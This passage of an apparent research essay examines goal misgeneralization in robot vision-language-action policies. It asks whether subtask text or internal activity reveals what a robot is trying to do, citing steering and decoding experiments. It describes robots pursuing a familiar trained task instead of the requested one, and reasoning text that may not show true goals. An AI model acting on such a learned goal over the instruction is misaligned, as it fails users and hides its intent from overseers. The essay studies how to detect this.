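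A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the robot was also able to follow the new instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of tests and the scene's old training task in 60.9%. In one group of scenes, removing the object that belonged to the old task raised π0.5's success at the requested task from 24.4% to 54.4%. This suggests that π0.5 could often do the requested task, but the familiar object led it to do something else. It still failed almost half the time with that object gone, so lack of skill explains part of the result.

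It isn't clear what the robots were pursuing. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 tended to go to an object's old place, and that this tendency was even stronger in the other five policies they tested. Their results for π0.5 differ from those of Jiang and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, π0.5 went to the place where that object had been in training, while Jiang and colleagues found that it mostly went for the scene's usual object. Both could be right if the usual object was in that place, or the two fine-tuned versions of π0.5 may have learned different behaviors.

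Xu and colleagues trace such habits to robot data in which each recording pairs many images and movements with only one instruction. In *ReSteer* (2026), a policy's visual features strongly indicated the task once the robot's work had changed the scene. In the cup example, the policy may process a scene with one chip bag already in the bin as a task of throwing things away.

*From Intention to Execution* measures intention separately from success, but defines it more narrowly. A trial counts as correct intention if the gripper comes close to the right object at any moment. On average, a fine-tuned π0 had the right intention in 84.5% of trials and completed the task in 30.4%. This measure helps separate the choice of object from the quality of the grasp. But it doesn't cover where the object should end up, so the robot that bins the cup would be scored as having the right intention if clearing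 the table required it to pick up the cup. The measure also counts a confusion between two objects as a wrong intention, even when the robot has the right goal and has misidentified an object.

### The argument from text to intent

The case for reading a robot's intent from its intermediate text depends on four premises.

1. Before it moves, the policy selects a step, and the text records that step.
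2. The policy computes the movement from the text, so the text isn't a commentary on a choice made elsewhere.
3. The policy selects steps because they serve its goal.
4. Different goals lead to different steps, so a reader can work back from the steps to the goal.

If all four hold, a log of subtasks shows what the robot is trying to achieve. Substitution tests give evidence about the second premise, but not the third or fourth. Consistency checks don't help much either. The five checks that Foutter and colleagues use for driving might catch the misperception if the robot had also described the cup, but they would miss the other three causes because none compares the text with the user's request.

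*ConflictBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in conflicts with humans, has an AI judge read an agent's written thoughts and actions after a failure. The judge records a failure of values if the agent weighed human life against its own task, and a lack of capability if it tried to help but misunderstood its environment or miscalculated. A subtask like "put the cup in the bin" gives such a judge almost no evidence of which kind of failure occurred.

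One objection to the third premise is that the text only imitates labels. Annotators usually describe a movement after it has happened, so the planner may have learned which words go with which pictures, with no goal behind them. One reply is that how a policy learned its words doesn't determine what they do now. If changing "bin" to "sink" redirects the arm, the text is part of the robot's control system. Also, the people who steered the robot had goals, and a planner that imitates their choices well in many situations may have to learn something about those goals.

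*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) gives some support to that last point. A network learned to predict goal-directed behavior in a grid world without any subgoal labels. Classifiers could identify the current subgoal from the network's internal activity with about 50% accuracy in the deeper layers, up from 30% in earlier ones. The result is modest and the setting very simple, but the network can't have learned the subgoals by imitating labels. The objection is therefore strongest against a single line of text from a planner that has seen many similar scenes.

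The other objection challenges the fourth premise, because a subtask states what to do but not why. In the cup example, all four explanations lead to the same subtask. A longer reasoning trace could include a reason, but if an AI model wrote the reasons in the training data to justify finished movements, the first objection applies to them too.

*Act with Intent* (2026) freezes the policy and trains small decoders to turn its internal features into a picture of the intended result and a statement of the movement's purpose. A picture of the cup in the sink would be good evidence for the poor plan, because only that explanation has the cup ending up there. A picture of the cup in the bin would fit all three of the other explanations. The purpose statement could distinguish between those three, but the decoder that produces it was trained to match supplied statements, so its output might also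 reflect what such labels usually contain.

The best reply to both objections relies on the robot's behavior. Suppose the robot clears 40 different tables. Each time, it puts cups, keys and unopened mail in the closest container and stops as soon as the table is bare. A goal of emptying the table would explain all of this, while misperception would require a separate mistake for each object. Consistent choices across varied scenes are evidence of a goal, even if every line of the log reads "tidy up the dishes".

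This reply is convincing, but it means that the evidence for the goal now comes from the robot's choices, and the text is useful mainly as a searchable record of them. Those choices can only distinguish between goals that would have made the robot act differently on those 40 tables. If none of the tables held anything fragile, the engineer wouldn't know whether the robot would also sweep a wine glass into a metal bin.

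### Whether these policies have goals of their own

A skeptic could argue that the text can't reveal a wrong goal, because a VLA policy learns to turn an image and an instruction into movement and has no goal beyond the instruction, as the network has processed it. On this view, a "learned goal" is just a failure to follow instructions, and the fourth column of the cup table describes a habit triggered by a familiar scene.

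Several results support the skeptic. A robot whose goal is to fetch the soup should find the soup when someone moves it, but the policies Zhang and colleagues tested mostly went to the old place. The activity that Grant and colleagues transferred between runs of π0.5 likewise encoded a route rather than an object to find. Even more capable systems can be hard to describe in terms of goals. In the LessWrong discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a commenter who seems to have worked on the 2022 paper recalls that language models in strange situations still looked competent in some ways but behaved so oddly that "we had trouble attributing any simple goal to them".

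The strongest evidence on the other side is that the robot's target can differ from the one in its instruction. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the network had encoded one object, but the arm competently fetched another. That shouldn't happen if the policy's only goal is the encoded instruction. The skeptic can still call the result a habit, but its target differs from the request, and *Goal Misgeneralization* requires only that the behavior be consistent with a goal.

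Experiments that edit the network's internal activity also suggest that it selects a task separately from computing the movement. Grant and colleagues ran policies without an instruction and edited the activity in the vision-language part of the network, at the positions where the instruction would normally be. In four of five designs, this restored the choice of the right task, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports separate control over what the policy perceives, which object it selects and where it locates that object. If this works reliably, an engineer could change only the perceived identity of the cup and see whether the robot still bins it.

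Such edits are better evidence than decoding alone, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) could read from π0.5's internal activity how much of a task remained, but couldn't meaningfully steer the robot with that signal. The signal was already present in the vision-language model before any robot training.

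The timing of an engineer's check on a planner's internal activity may also matter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tried to predict a language model's coming actions from its internal activity. The best decoder for the next action used activity from after the model had written its reasoning, and was right 66.5% of the time. Activity from before the reasoning worked better for predicting the next five actions together. A decoder using it got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing among four possible actions at each step. If robot planners behave similarly, an engineer looking for a longer plan may do better to examine activity from just before the planner writes its subtask.

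The evidence supports a limited kind of separate goal. These policies contain something that selects among the tasks they have learned, and it can select one the user didn't ask for. There is much less evidence that they pursue an outcome by whatever means are available. Most of the experiments used policies that probably generated no subtasks, so they don't show whether a separate planner has more flexible goals.

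An engineer could test this in the cup example by putting a lid on the bin. A planner whose goal is to empty the table should name another container, such as the sink or a box on the floor. One that has only learned to write "in the bin" for cups would probably write the same subtask again.
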